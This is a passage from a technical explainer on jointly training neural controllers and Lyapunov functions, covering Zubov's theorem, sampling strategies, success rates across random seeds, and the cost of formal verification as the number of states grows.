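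The share of the box filled by real regions of attraction, which are not balls, shrinks similarly as the number of states grows. Dividing Li and colleagues' average region volumes by the volumes of the example boxes they list gives 15 to 29 percent for systems with two states, 0.6 percent for the cartpole (four states), and 0.16 to 0.4 percent for three systems with six. The cartpole's region has the same volume as a box 28 percent as wide in every direction, yet only about six of every 1,000 random states from the full box would land in it.

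### What training on outside states does

In Tedrake's example x′ = −x + x³, the true region of attraction is the interval from −1 to 1. At x = 1.5 the state moves away from the target, so V decreases over time there only if it slopes downward in that direction. V must therefore peak somewhere between 0 and 1.5, and the certified region cannot extend past that peak. If all the training states lie outside the true region, they don't determine where the peak is. A V that peaks at 0.1 can satisfy the decrease condition at all of them, but the certified region is then only a small interval around the target.

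Training only on inside states has the opposite problem. V = ½x² decreases at every nonzero state between −0.5 and 0.5, so samples from that interval give zero loss and the region stops growing.

In joint learning, a better way to deal with a state outside the region is to change the controller until the state converges. But gradient descent may reshape V instead, and a controller with random parameters is a poor starting point. Fixing a violation at one state can also cause one at another, as happened with the pendulum and its weak motor. When nearly every search starts outside the region, new counterexamples arrive faster than training removes the old ones. Li and colleagues cap the number of stored counterexamples and keep only the worst violations, but this doesn't help if most of those lie where the current controller cannot stabilize the system.

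The earlier methods mostly avoided this by starting from an LQR controller or one trained by reinforcement learning, which leaves fewer violations to repair. Li and colleagues object that the starting controller needs careful tuning for each system and that the final region tends to be conservative.

### Zubov's theorem

Sampling on both sides of the boundary requires an estimate of where the boundary is. An ordinary Lyapunov function doesn't provide one, because V can take any value at the boundary. The Soviet mathematician Vladimir Zubov found conditions that fix that value.

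Suppose a function W is defined on a set A around the target, and

- W is 0 at the target and between 0 and 1 at every other state in A,
- W approaches 1 at the boundary of A and far from the target,
- W′ = −Ψ(x)(1 − W) throughout A, where Ψ is positive except at the target.

Then A is exactly the region of attraction. Zubov's condition is an equation that has a solution only on the true region, whereas many functions can satisfy the usual decrease inequality on many different sets.

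The reason is that L = −ln(1 − W) is finite inside A and infinite at the boundary, and by the equation it falls at the rate Ψ. A motion that starts inside A has a finite L that only decreases, so it cannot reach the boundary. A motion that starts outside cannot enter A, because if we ran it backward from a state inside, L would have to rise to infinity in a finite time, which is impossible at a finite rate.

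There is also a formula for W. Add up the distance from the target, raised to some power p, along the whole future motion:

J(x) = ∫₀^∞ ‖x(t)‖ᵖ dt

This resembles the LQR's cost-to-go without the penalty on torque. J is finite if the motion converges quickly enough and infinite if it never converges. A network cannot represent a function that grows without limit near the boundary, a difficulty that *Learning Robust Regions of Attraction Using Rollout-Enhanced Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (2025) also gives as the reason for using a bounded version. The remedy is to set W = tanh(aJ), where a is a positive constant. Since J falls at the rate ‖x‖ᵖ, the chain rule gives

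W′ = −a(1 + W)(1 − W)‖x‖ᵖ

which is Zubov's equation with Ψ = a(1 + W)‖x‖ᵖ.

Liu, Meng and colleagues (2023), in *Physics-Informed Neural Network Lyapunov Functions*, work out J for x′ = −x + x³. With p = 2 it is −½ ln(1 − x²), and with a = 1 the tanh form simplifies to

W = x²/(2 − x²)

W is 0.14 at x = 0.5, 0.68 at x = 0.9, and 1 at the boundary. The set where W is at most 0.95 extends to x = 0.987, so it covers nearly all of the true region of attraction.

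The power p has to suit the system. Liu and colleagues give the example x′ = −x³, whose state converges to the target from every starting point, but so slowly that J is infinite for p = 2. W would then be 1 at every state except the target. With p = 2.5, J is finite and the construction works.

### Learning Zubov's function with a network

Researchers first used the theorem for systems with fixed dynamics and no controller to learn. In *Data-Driven Computational Methods for the Domain of Attraction and Zubov's Equation*, Kang, Sun and Xu (2021) trained a neural network on a model of the New England power grid with ten generators. They also proved that a suitable neural network exists whose error grows at most with the cube of the number of generators and shrinks with the square root of the number of neurons. Increasing the number of neurons as the sixth power of the number of generators is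 therefore enough to keep the error from growing. This growth is steep but not exponential, so the size of the neural network need not be the obstacle for these power systems, although the proof doesn't guarantee that training will find a suitable network.

Liu and colleagues trained a network directly on Zubov's equation and checked the result with dReal. On the Van der Pol oscillator, a standard two-state test system, the verified region covered 95.6 percent of the true region of attraction, against 94.2 percent for a sum-of-squares polynomial of degree six. On a stiffer version, where some motions are much faster than others, the figures were 85.1 and 70.9 percent. The highest levels they could verify were 0.898 and 0.640, although in theory every level below 1 should pass. A learned function satisfies Zubov's equation only approximately, so it still needs a verifier.

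When the controller is also learning, each update changes the true region, and V has to change to match. Wang and Fazlyab's 2024 method already combined Zubov's equation with a learned controller. Li and colleagues adapted its loss and changed how the program chooses the training states, the box and the target values for V.

### Estimating the region

The 2025 method trains in two stages. The estimation stage produces a mostly working controller and a rough V, and the refinement stage removes the remaining counterexamples. V is a network whose output passes through a sigmoid, which keeps it strictly between 0 and 1. The current estimate of the region is the set where V is at most c, a threshold slightly below 1.

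The estimation stage starts from random parameters and repeats these steps:

1. Draw random states. Use PGD to move one batch into the estimated region and another to where V is as close to 1 as possible.
2. At regular intervals, simulate the closed loop from states inside the estimate. Keep the motions that converge, and resize the box to contain them all, with some margin.
3. Adjust V towards Zubov's function for the current controller.
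4. Adjust the controller so that V falls faster at the sampled states, with V held fixed.

The first step keeps the mix of states inside and outside the region the same however little of the box the region fills, provided V is roughly right. Li and colleagues usually set c to 0.95 but lower it to about 0.9 for systems with more state variables, because V may fit Zubov's equation less well.

The second step removes a limit that a fixed box imposes. A mass at position 1, moving outward at speed 1 with a motor that can accelerate it by at most 1, travels another 0.5 before it stops, even at full braking. No controller can keep it inside a box from −1 to 1, so no method that requires motions to stay in that box can certify this starting state. Li and colleagues started with this box for such a mass and ended with one that reached positions up to 27.6 and speeds up to 9.6. The cartpole's box grew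 from 0.4 in every direction to between 3.6 and 13.2, depending on the direction.

For the 2D quadrotor, the final box allows tilts of up to 12 radians, almost two full turns, and angular speeds of about 14 turns per second. The model treats a drone that has made a full turn as being in a different state from one that has not. Some of the volume gained by widening the box may therefore have little practical value.

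### A target value from a short simulation

In the third step, V needs values to imitate. Computing J exactly would mean simulating every motion until it converges, and some take much longer than others. Li and colleagues simulate only up to a short time T and let V supply the rest:

target = tanh(a∫₀ᵀ ‖x(t)‖ᵖ dt + tanh⁻¹(V(x(T))))

In the one-state example with a = 1 and p = 2, a trajectory starting at 0.8 reaches 0.629 after half a unit of time and adds 0.259 to the integral. The true W at 0.629 is 0.246, and its inverse tanh is 0.252. Adding 0.259 gives 0.511, whose tanh is 0.471, the true W at 0.8.

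If V is wrong at the end of the short motion, the target is wrong too. For example, if V were 0.5 at 0.629, the target at 0.8 would be 0.67. Correct values have to spread gradually from the two places where the answer is known. These are the target state, where the loss pushes V close to 0, and the surface of a box twice the current size, where the loss pushes V towards 1. Li and colleagues found that training works best when these two loss terms have high weights and the term for the error in Zubov's equation has a low one. They suspect this is because the Zubov term makes the loss harder to minimize.

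They found that T can be as short as 0.01 seconds, and that about 50 simulation steps of 0.001 seconds are often enough. In discrete time, the simulation can be a single step. *Learning Maximal Lyapunov Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning-based Controllers* (Tariq, Barreau and Akhtar, 2026) uses the rule that the total cost from a state equals the cost of the current step plus the total cost from the next state. It applies this rule to controllers already trained with reinforcement learning, so only V has to be trained.

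### Refinement with counterexamples

After the estimation stage, almost all motions from the estimated region converge, but V still rises at some states. Now counterexamples are useful, because there are fewer of them and small changes can remove them. PGD looks for states that make the smallest of three quantities as large as possible:

V′(x), V(x) − c₁, c − V(x)

All three are positive only if V rises at x and V(x) lies between c₁ and c, where c₁ is slightly above the value of V at the target. The search therefore excludes states outside the estimated region, where V does not have to fall.

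The training loss penalizes positive V′ at the states found. On its own, this penalty could undo the earlier work, because training can also remove a violation by distorting the level sets. A regularization term therefore keeps V at the target between its value before refinement and c₁. It also keeps V close to 1 on the surface of the box, so that the estimated region stays away from the sides, where motions could escape. Li and colleagues report that version 2.0 of FOSSIL lacks a condition at the edge of the domain and occasionally returns a controller that fails to stabilize the system.

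The sigmoid never outputs exactly 0, so V is not guaranteed to have its lowest point at the target, and the search has to leave out the states nearest it. In *Universal Approximation of Maximal Lyapunov Functions with Anchored Neural Networks*, Liu (2026) explains why a closer fit does not fix this. In the one-state example, W has a slope of only 0.01 at x = 0.01, so an error of 0.02 in the slope is enough to make V rise there. Liu instead multiplies a known local Lyapunov function by the exponential of a network, which guarantees decrease near the target whatever the network's parameters. He proves that such functions can certify any bounded part of the region that stays clear of its boundary, but does not say how large the network must be.

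Li and colleagues' excluded sets are small in volume. For the cartpole, the set takes up 0.003 percent of the region's volume, but in four dimensions that corresponds to about 7 percent of its width. For the 2D quadrotor, none of 50 million random states landed in the excluded set, but only about 80,000 of them would have landed in the region itself. That is too few to rule out a set a tenth as wide as the region, which in six dimensions would have a millionth of its volume and would probably have contained none of the samples.

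### Removing one part at a time

Li and colleagues tested the parts of their method on the cartpole and the 2D quadrotor, using three checks. The weakest simulates motions from random states in the estimated region to see whether they all converge. A stricter one runs a strong PGD search for violations of the conditions, and the strictest is a formal proof with α,β-CROWN. The table shows the share of runs that passed.

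| System | Training | Simulated motions | PGD search | Formal proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole (4 states) | Counterexamples only | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| | Both stages, random sampling | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| | Estimation only | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| | Full method | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 2D quadrotor (6 states) | Counterexamples only | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| | Both stages, random sampling | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| | Estimation only | 100% | 0% | 0% |
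| | Full method | 100% | 100% | none for the full region |

The runs with random sampling give the most direct support for the volume argument. Both stages and the growing box stayed the same, and only the way the program chose its training states changed, but no run produced a controller that passed even the simulation check. The runs that used only the estimation stage show that a controller can work well while its certificate is wrong.

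The runs that used counterexamples alone did not have the LQR start that earlier methods relied on, so they show only that counterexamples cannot build a controller from scratch on these two systems. With that start, Wu and colleagues' counterexample method produced a proof for the cartpole on every seed, though for a tiny region. *Neural-NPV Control* (2026) uses the opposite order, first training on counterexamples over the whole region of interest and then enlarging the certified region with a loss based on the level sets of V.

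Training can still succeed when the region is small. Shi and colleagues trained successfully on the 2D quadrotor with a region that filled only about 1 percent of the box, using a loss that covers the whole box instead of sampling it. Random sampling fails in Li and colleagues' experiments because it rarely supplies the states inside the region that their estimation stage has to learn from.

α,β-CROWN could not complete a proof for the full quadrotor region. It did prove that trajectories starting where V is at most 0.2 never leave that set, but not that they converge. If V follows the tanh form, the total cost J at V = 0.2 is about a seventh of its value at the edge of the estimated region, where V is 0.89.

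### The quadrotor with twelve states

The largest test was the 3D quadrotor, which has twelve states. The estimation stage consistently produced a working controller for it, taking 1.3 hours on average, compared with 1.2 hours for the cartpole and 1.6 for the 2D quadrotor. The times are similar partly because this stage has a fixed length, but that length was still enough for twelve states.

Refinement did not work as well. Even after long training on counterexamples, a longer PGD search with more starting points often found new ones. Yet Li and colleagues simulated more than a million motions from the estimated region, and all of them converged.

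These two findings are compatible because V can rise at a state from which the drone still returns to its target. Squared distance failed as a Lyapunov function for the linear pendulum in the same way, although the controller was good. The counterexamples are therefore evidence against this V as a certificate for the controller, whose behavior the simulations test.

The evidence for the controller is strong but statistical. If the million starting states were independent random draws, we can be 95 percent confident that fewer than about three in a million fail. But in twelve dimensions, a patch of failing states with three millionths of the region's volume can be 35 percent as wide as the region in every direction. Random simulations could easily miss a patch of that size, and a gust of wind could push the drone into it, whereas a proof would rule out any such patch.

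A faster verifier would not have produced that proof, because training had not yet found a V that satisfies the decrease condition. PGD found real counterexamples for the twelve-state system, and no verifier can prove a condition that is false. A smaller sublevel set of the same V might still pass, but Li and colleagues report no proof for one. On the six-state 2D quadrotor, PGD found no violations, but the verifier could not finish.

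Tariq and colleagues relied on a similar mix of evidence. They proved their regions only for rotations in a plane, which take one number to describe. For rotations and rigid motions described by three to six numbers, they used sampling and adversarial search.

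## How often joint training succeeds across random seeds

Many of the times and region sizes in the previous sections are averages over successful runs only, and the same method may fail on the same system with another seed. The verifier rejects the failures, so they waste time but don't compromise safety. If a method works on a fraction p of seeds, restarting it until it succeeds takes 1/p attempts on average, unless p is zero, in which case it never succeeds.

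### Ten seeds on 24 versions of two systems

Lu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Lyapunov Stability Learning with Nonlinear Control via Inductive Biases*, measured success rates on a pendulum and a vehicle following a circular path, each with two states. They used ten seeds for each of 15 pendulums (five masses and three lengths) and nine path-following tasks (three curvatures and three speeds), for 150 pendulum cases and 90 path-following cases. They compared their own new method with those of Chang and colleagues, Dai and colleagues, and Zhou and colleagues, whose 2022 method extends Chang's to unknown dynamics.

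The new method leaves less for training to do. V is the squared length of φ(x) − φ(x*), where φ is a network and x* is the target, plus a small extra term. It is therefore zero at the target and never negative. There is no separate network for the controller. With one motor, the torque is

u = −(∇V·f)/(∇V·g) − q₁ tanh(q₂ ∇V·g)

where f is the motion with the motor off and g is the effect of one unit of torque. The first part cancels the change in V that would happen without the motor, and the second part makes V fall. Take the tilted bowl and the linearized pendulum at the state (1, 0). With the motor off, V rises at a rate of 1, and each unit of torque changes that rate by 1. The first part is therefore −1. With Lu and colleagues' settings, q₁ = 2 and q₂ = 1,000, the second part is −2, so V′ = −2. They clip the first part to what the motor can supply, so V can still rise where the motor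 reaches its limit, and training has to remove those violations.

The extra term in V should keep V positive everywhere except at the target. But the formula squares the sum of the coordinates, so the term is also zero at states such as (1, −1), and V is positive there only if the network makes it positive.

Most of the methods were run a second time with a shaping term in the loss, which penalizes the difference between V and a round, bowl-shaped function. The table shows the share of cases that succeeded.

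| Method | Pendulum | Pendulum, with shaping | Path following | Path following, with shaping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | 12% | 36.7% | 44.4% | 43.3% |
| Chang and colleagues | 54.7% | 89.3% | failed | failed |
| Dai and colleagues | 69.3% | not run | 28.9% | not run |
| New method | 90% | 98.7% | 55.6% | 96.7% |

These rates mix the effect of the seed with the effect of the system. For example, 55.6 percent is 50 successes in 90 cases. Nearly half the seeds may fail on each path-following task, or five tasks may always succeed and four always fail. Restarting with a new seed would help only in the first case.

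A method with a high success rate can also produce poor certificates. Without shaping, the new method's regions for the pendulum had an average area of 4.2, less than the 6.9 that the LQR's quadratic function certifies without training. Dai and colleagues' method succeeded less often, but its regions averaged 30.8. Shaping raised the new method's average to 31.3, but too much weight on the shaping term reduced the success rate and eventually the area too.

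Failed runs usually take longer than successful ones, because they continue until they reach a limit. The next table gives average times for the pendulum without shaping. The last column is the average time over all runs divided by the success rate, which estimates the time to obtain one certificate.

| Method | Successful runs | All runs | Time per certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chang and colleagues | 43 seconds | 143 seconds | 4 minutes |
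| New method | 171 seconds | 524 seconds | 10 minutes |
| Zhou and colleagues | 190 seconds | 614 seconds | 1.4 hours |
| Dai and colleagues | 5,497 seconds | 15,236 seconds | 6.1 hours |

On path following, Dai and colleagues' method averaged 21,724 seconds (about six hours) per case, or about 21 hours per certificate. Lu and colleagues also write that no case took more than five hours, which is inconsistent with that average. Dai and colleagues' method is slower partly because its exact solver runs on ordinary processors, while the new method runs entirely on a graphics processor.

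### Successes that are not certificates

Zhou's method, like Chang's, excludes a ball around the target from verification. When Lu and colleagues inspected the results that had passed, they found three kinds of flaw:

- In the mildest cases, which they call acceptable, the lowest point of V lies slightly off the target, and the system settles close to the target instead of at it.
- In rough cases, V rises in a patch around the target that is small enough to fit inside the ball.
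- In fake cases, V is not a Lyapunov function at all, and training has found a shape that passes only because the verifier ignores the ball.

They blame the excluded ball for the low success rates of these two methods. The ball does explain the false successes, but it can hardly explain the failures, because excluding states makes a check easier to pass. The runs that failed would also have failed without the ball, and the success rates would have been even lower. In the failed run they illustrate, training got stuck while the patch where V rises still extended beyond the ball. The ball only determines how large such a patch may be before the run counts as a failure.

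The new method excludes no ball, but its success criterion is weaker in that it checks the decrease condition only at grid points. For the pendulum, the grid has a spacing of 0.002 and about 16 million states. Like the grid that Richards and colleagues used, it cannot prove the condition close to the target. The 90 percent is therefore the share of runs that passed a check on a very dense grid. The rates for the earlier methods come from solvers that cover every state outside the ball or, in Dai and colleagues' case, every state in the box up to a small tolerance.

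Lu and colleagues also applied their method to a spacecraft with four states and a 2D quadrotor with six. For each system, they show V decreasing along ten simulated trajectories but give no success rates, so their seed experiments cover only two-state systems.

### Five seeds on eleven systems

Li and colleagues compared success rates on systems with two to twelve states, using five seeds per system. The weak motor here can supply at most 1.02 times the greatest torque gravity exerts, and the strong one 8.15 times. A dash means the method did not cover that system.

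| System | States | Wu and colleagues | Yang and colleagues | CT-BaB | Zubov-guided method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Van der Pol oscillator | 2 | – | 80% | 80% | 100% |
| Double integrator | 2 | – | 60% | 60% | 100% |
| Pendulum, strong motor | 2 | 100% | 100% | 80% | 100% |
| Pendulum, weak motor | 2 | – | 60% | 40% | 100% |
| Path tracking, wide steering limit | 2 | 100% | 100% | 60% | 100% |
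| Path tracking, narrow steering limit | 2 | – | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Cartpole | 4 | 100% | – | 20% | 100% |
| PVTOL | 6 | – | – | 80% | 100% (PGD search) |
| 2D quadrotor | 6 | – | 100% | 80% | 100% (PGD search) |
| Ducted fan | 6 | – | – | – | 100% (PGD search) |
| 3D quadrotor | 12 | – | – | – | 100% (simulation) |

The last column counts formal proofs only for systems with two or four states. The larger systems passed the weaker checks given in brackets, so 100 percent in every row doesn't mean certification remained equally reliable. The figures for Wu and colleagues' method match the region sizes in their paper, so they probably come from its ten seeds rather than from five new runs.

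The conference slides of Li and colleagues show a 0 percent success rate for Yang's method on the cartpole and for Wu's on the 2D quadrotor. In the paper, they put dashes in both places and explain that the methods would be hard to extend to these systems. The zeros on the slides therefore probably don't represent failed runs.

Among the earlier methods, CT-BaB, which Shi and colleagues train on verifier bounds, has results for the widest range of systems. It succeeded in 21 of 30 runs on two-state systems, one of five on the cartpole, and eight of ten on six-state systems. If the number of states alone determined the success rate, CT-BaB should have done worse on the six-state systems than on the cartpole. For the pendulum, the torque limit may matter more, since the methods of Yang and Shi together succeeded in nine of ten runs with the strong motor and five of ten with the weak one. But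 CT-BaB did better on path tracking with the tighter steering limit, so it is uncertain whether tighter limits generally lower the success rate.

### What five runs can show

Five runs say little about a success rate. A method that works on 48 percent of seeds would still succeed five times in a row about once in 40 attempts, which is the usual cutoff at each end of a 95 percent confidence interval. The intervals for each possible result are as follows:

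| Successes in five runs | 95% interval for the true rate |
|---|---|
| 5 | 48 to 100% |
| 4 | 28 to 99% |
| 3 | 15 to 95% |
| 2 | 5 to 85% |
| 1 | 1 to 72% |
| 0 | 0 to 52% |

The contrast between CT-BaB's results on the cartpole and the 2D quadrotor is therefore only weak evidence that the true success rates differ. Even if the rates were equal, five successes in ten runs would split one to four between the systems, or more unevenly, about one time in five. The results are some evidence against a simple decline in success rate as the number of states grows, but there are too few runs to rule one out.

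Pooling runs across systems gives firmer comparisons between methods. On the seven systems with formal proofs, the Zubov-guided method succeeded in all 35 runs and CT-BaB in 22, a difference that is very unlikely to be due to chance. It could still reflect how carefully Li and colleagues tuned each method. They list difficult tuning in their slides as one of the main limitations of the earlier methods, so outsiders may well get worse results than a method's designers.

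Distinguishing reliably between true success rates of 60 and 80 percent requires about 80 runs of each method. The Zubov-guided method takes almost five hours to train on the 2D quadrotor, so 80 runs would take more than two weeks on one machine. This probably explains why studies of larger systems use so few seeds.

Successful runs can also differ from seed to seed. Removing the remaining counterexamples for the 2D quadrotor took 3.3 hours on average, with a standard deviation of 2.0 hours. The standard deviation of the final region's volume was 70 percent of the average, compared with 5 percent for the pendulum with a strong motor. But in six dimensions, a region with 70 percent more volume is only about 9 percent wider.

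### How training settles on the wrong answer

The one-state example shows how the starting values can decide the outcome. The next state is again 1.5x + u with u = −kx, and V has to fall by 10 percent per step. But now let V = a|x|, so that training can also change the slope a. At x = 1 the violation is

a(0.6 − k)

Gradient descent can reduce the violation by raising k, which improves the controller, or by lowering a, which flattens V. The slope of the violation is −a with respect to k and 0.6 − k with respect to a. If the steps are small, a² − (0.6 − k)² stays constant during training, so whichever of a and 0.6 − k starts smaller reaches zero first.

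Starting from a = 0.5 and k = 0.2, training ends at k = 0.6 and a = 0.3, which gives a valid certificate. Starting from a = 0.5 and k = 0, it ends at a = 0 and k = 0.27. V is then zero everywhere, so all the sampled violations are zero, but the controller still lets the state grow by 23 percent per step. Training is stuck at this point because the gradient for k is also zero and the loss term that penalizes negative values of V keeps a from becoming negative.

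Starting from the LQR controller avoids this outcome. With equal penalty weights, LQR gives k = 1.09, so training begins with no violation. A shaping term also helps because it penalizes a flat V, which may partly explain why shaping raised most of the success rates that Lu and colleagues measured.

The loss for a real network has more terms, and they compete in the same way. The losses that Lu and colleagues criticize have up to four terms, one each for the decrease of V, its positivity, its value at the target and its slope there. Each term has a weight, and a set of weights that works for one system may fail on another. Li and colleagues let training adjust the loss weights automatically, yet they still list them among the settings that need care.

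In joint training, each network's objective also changes whenever the other network is updated. A V that decreases under one controller may rise after that controller's next update, and the controller is trained on slopes of V that may be wrong. If the controller changes too quickly, V never fits the current controller. When the motor is at its limit, as in the hand-worked training step for the pendulum, small changes to the controller have no effect. A random controller with large outputs may start with the motor at its limit over much of the box.

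### Training without an LQR start

Grande, Peruffo and colleagues (2023), in *Augmented Neural Lyapunov Control*, tried to make Chang and colleagues' method work from random parameters. They argue that preparing an LQR takes time and expertise, and they made four changes to the training loop:

1. V and the controller have separate learning rates, which set the size of their gradient steps.
2. Both rates rise and fall in cycles. The large steps can shake training out of a poor solution without discarding its progress, as a full restart would.
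3. Before each call to dReal, the program checks V on a grid, which is much faster and can return many counterexamples at once.
4. When the stored counterexamples reach a limit, the program deletes the oldest but keeps all the original random states. This matters because dReal often returns nearly the same state several times in a row, and training then fits that small area at the expense of the rest.

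They tested both methods on a pendulum with 50 seeds per setup, allowing 1,000 training iterations per attempt.

| Method | Attempts per seed | LQR start | Random start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chang and colleagues | 1 | 52% | 0% |
| Chang and colleagues | up to 2 | 78% | 0% |
| Augmented method | 1 | 84% | 60% |

In the first two rows, allowing a second attempt raised the success rate from 52 to 78 percent. Two independent attempts should succeed 77 percent of the time, so failure from the LQR start seems to be mostly a matter of chance. From a random start, no run succeeded in either setup. With 50 failures in 50 runs, the true success rate is probably below 7 percent, so a user might need dozens of restarts.

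The improvement from 0 to 60 percent is far too large to be chance, but the four changes may not be the only cause. The augmented method's network for V has linear and squaring layers, which make V a quadratic function, so training has a much smaller family of functions to search than with Chang and colleagues' tanh networks.

Grande and colleagues also tested the Lorenz equations, a simplified, chaotic model of atmospheric convection with three states, and seven of ten seeds succeeded. They gave each state its own input, which makes the system easier to control. With V = x₁² + x₂² + x₃², the nonlinear terms cancel in V′, and the feedback u₂ = −36x₂ alone makes V fall everywhere. Because the problem has such a short solution by hand, a 70 percent success rate suggests that the method is still unreliable from a random start.

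Two studies from 2026 kept the LQR start for this reason. Wei and colleagues write that training from random parameters frequently fails for systems with many states. Ledesma Martin and Pauli also report frequent failure, and their test systems have only two states.

With the LQR start, both groups had high success rates. Wei and colleagues trained on systems with two to eight states under 16 combinations of system and Lipschitz bound, and all four seeds succeeded in each. These 64 successes in 64 runs suggest an average rate of at least 94 percent. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that removing every violation takes some tuning. Their boxes for the larger systems are also small, so the LQR is already close to a solution there. Ledesma Martin and Pauli tested six forms of V on two systems with five seeds each, and 59 of the 60 runs produced a certificate within 15 minutes. The seed still affected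 how long a run took. On path tracking, one form of V needed an average of 7.2 rounds of training and verification, with a standard deviation of 6.6.

An LQR start is therefore very effective where it is available, and it takes little work when the dynamics are known. It is not always necessary, because Li and colleagues' method consistently produced a working controller from random parameters, even with twelve states, although all of their runs that used only counterexamples failed.

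### Separating the number of states from everything else

None of these comparisons varies only the number of states. A cartpole and a quadrotor also differ in their motors, their time scales and the size of the box, and any of these could affect the success rate.

Random starts are likely to get worse as states are added. For the linearized pendulum, the controller u = −k₁x₁ − k₂x₂ is stabilizing only if k₁ is above 1 and k₂ is above 0. If we draw both gains from a standard normal distribution, this happens about 8 percent of the time. For three separate pendulums with their own controllers, which have six states, the chance that all three are stable is about one in 2,000. For six pendulums, with twelve states, it is about one in four million, although each pendulum still needs the same two gains and is no harder to control. These are the chances of starting with a stabilizing controller,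 not of training successfully, since training can often repair an unstable controller, as the 60 percent in Grande and colleagues' experiment shows.

A ring system that Wei and colleagues describe would suit a direct test. Each state influences its neighbour and has its own input:

xᵢ′ = sin(xᵢ − xᵢ₊₁) + uᵢ

In the ring, the last state connects back to the first. If the inputs are strong enough, the controller uᵢ = −3xᵢ and the sum of the squared states prove stability for any number of states. The sine is never larger in size than its argument, so the coupling can raise the sum at a rate of at most four times its value, while the controller lowers it at six times its value. Because the same solution works at every size, any fall in the success rate as states are added would come from training and not from a harder control problem. Wei and colleagues used the ring with up to eight states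 to compare the sizes of certified regions, which were larger than the LQR's throughout. Repeating that experiment with many seeds, from both LQR and random starts, would directly measure how the number of states affects training.

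## What verification costs as states are added

After training succeeds, a verifier still has to prove the result for every state in the region. If it cuts each axis of the domain into 100 intervals, a system with two states has 10⁴ cells, one with six has 10¹² and one with twelve has 10²⁴. At a billion cells per second, checking them all takes an instant for two states, 17 minutes for six and 32 million years for twelve. Verifiers avoid most of this work by cutting the domain finely only where they have to. How much they can avoid depends on the dynamics and on V as well as on the number of states. In one recent comparison, a system with four states took far longer than one with ten.

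### How splitting saves work, and where it stops helping

Branch-and-bound splits a piece only when the bounds on it are inconclusive, so one large piece can replace millions of cells where V falls steeply. Near the target, V′ approaches zero, so the bounds have to be more accurate and the pieces smaller.

Suppose the bounds settle any piece whose width is at most half its distance from the target, measured by the largest coordinate in absolute value. In a box from −1 to 1 in each of n coordinates, the outer layer contains the states with at least one coordinate beyond 0.5 in absolute value. Covering it takes 8ⁿ − 4ⁿ pieces of width 0.25. The next layer inward is half as large and takes the same number of pieces at half the width. Ten layers reach to within 0.001 of the target.

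| States | Pieces in one layer | Pieces in ten layers | Uniform grid with the smallest width |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 48 | 480 | 1.7 × 10⁷ |
| 6 | 258,048 | 2.6 million | 4.7 × 10²¹ |
| 12 | 6.9 × 10¹⁰ | 6.9 × 10¹¹ | 2.2 × 10⁴³ |

The savings are large, but the number of pieces still grows exponentially with the number of states, at a rate that depends on how tight the bounds are. If the bounds were tight enough to settle pieces twice as wide in every dimension, the count would fall by a factor of 4 for two states and 4,096 for twelve. Slightly loose bounds, which hardly matter for a pendulum, can therefore make a proof for a drone impractical.

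A verifier can sometimes barely split an axis, because linear bounds are exact along any variable that enters the formulas linearly. For the eight-dimensional lidar quadrotor, the proof by Shi and colleagues needed 2.7 billion boxes after training. A uniform grid of that size would have only 15 cells per axis.

Splitting cannot settle a piece where the decrease condition fails or holds with no margin. For the linearized pendulum, using squared distance as V gives V′ = −4x₂², which is zero along the line x₂ = 0. Every piece that touches this line stays unsettled however small it gets, and the number of such pieces doubles each time their width halves. With twelve states, the surface where one state is zero has eleven dimensions, so each halving multiplies the number of pieces along it by 2,048.

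### Timings from two to six states

Li and colleagues timed α,β-CROWN and dReal on the functions from their Zubov-guided training, in continuous time.

| System | States | dReal | α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Path tracking, wide steering limit | 2 | 114 seconds | 3.8 seconds |
| Path tracking, narrow steering limit | 2 | 142 seconds | 3.7 seconds |
| Double integrator | 2 | 359 seconds | 3.0 seconds |
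| Pendulum, strong motor | 2 | 1,480 seconds | 3.6 seconds |
| Pendulum, weak motor | 2 | 1,709 seconds | 3.9 seconds |
| Van der Pol oscillator | 2 | 39,265 seconds | 3.9 seconds |
| Cartpole | 4 | no result | 76,443 seconds |
| 2D quadrotor, thin band only | 6 | not reported | 209,504 seconds |

α,β-CROWN took 21 hours to verify the cartpole and 58 hours to verify the quadrotor. Going from two states to four multiplied the time by about 20,000. The true increase may be larger, because much of the four seconds for the two-state system was probably startup. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* reports 5.6 seconds of overhead for α,β-CROWN on the competition's machines.

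Not all of this can be attributed to the two extra states. dReal's times differ by a factor of 345 among systems that all have two states. The formulas for the cartpole's accelerations also divide by an expression that contains the square of a sine, and its box extends to 13.2 in two of the four directions. Yang and colleagues verified a cartpole with the same tool in 129 seconds, but in discrete time, and for a function whose certified region had a volume of about 0.02, compared with about 306 here.

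For the quadrotor, the verifier checked only the states where V lies between 0.2 and 0.20001. This band is almost a surface, and on a grid with 100 cells per axis it would pass through about 10¹⁰ of the 10¹² cells. Checking it still took more than two days, and the resulting proof does not establish convergence.

The bisection that Yang and colleagues used would have made these times longer, because it repeats the whole verification for each trial level. Ten rounds on the cartpole could have taken nearly nine days. Li and colleagues instead narrow the band during a single run to exclude any counterexample the verifier finds. Narrowing the band only removes requirements, so every piece that has passed remains valid.

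They also tightened the bounds on the slope of V. The slope of tanh is 1 − tanh². α,β-CROWN could already bound this by bounding tanh and then the square, but the errors of the two steps add up. Their version bounds the bell-shaped slope curve directly with straight lines.

### What the hardness results say

Complexity theory gives some reason to expect verification time to grow steeply as states are added. Deciding stability for cubic systems is NP-hard, as mentioned earlier, so unless P = NP, no algorithm can always give the right answer in time that grows only polynomially with the length of the input. *On the Difficulty of Deciding Asymptotic Stability of Cubic Homogeneous Vector Fields* (2011) proves that the problem is NP-hard in a strong sense, meaning that it remains hard even when the coefficients have few digits. Some other NP-hard problems, such as finding numbers in a list that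 add up to a given total, are hard only when the numbers are very large.

This result applies to every method, whether or not it uses a Lyapunov function. *Stability of Polynomial Differential Equations* extends it to several related questions, including whether a system has a quadratic Lyapunov function and whether any controller can stabilize it. The mathematician Vladimir Arnold made the stronger conjecture that no algorithm can decide stability for every polynomial system.

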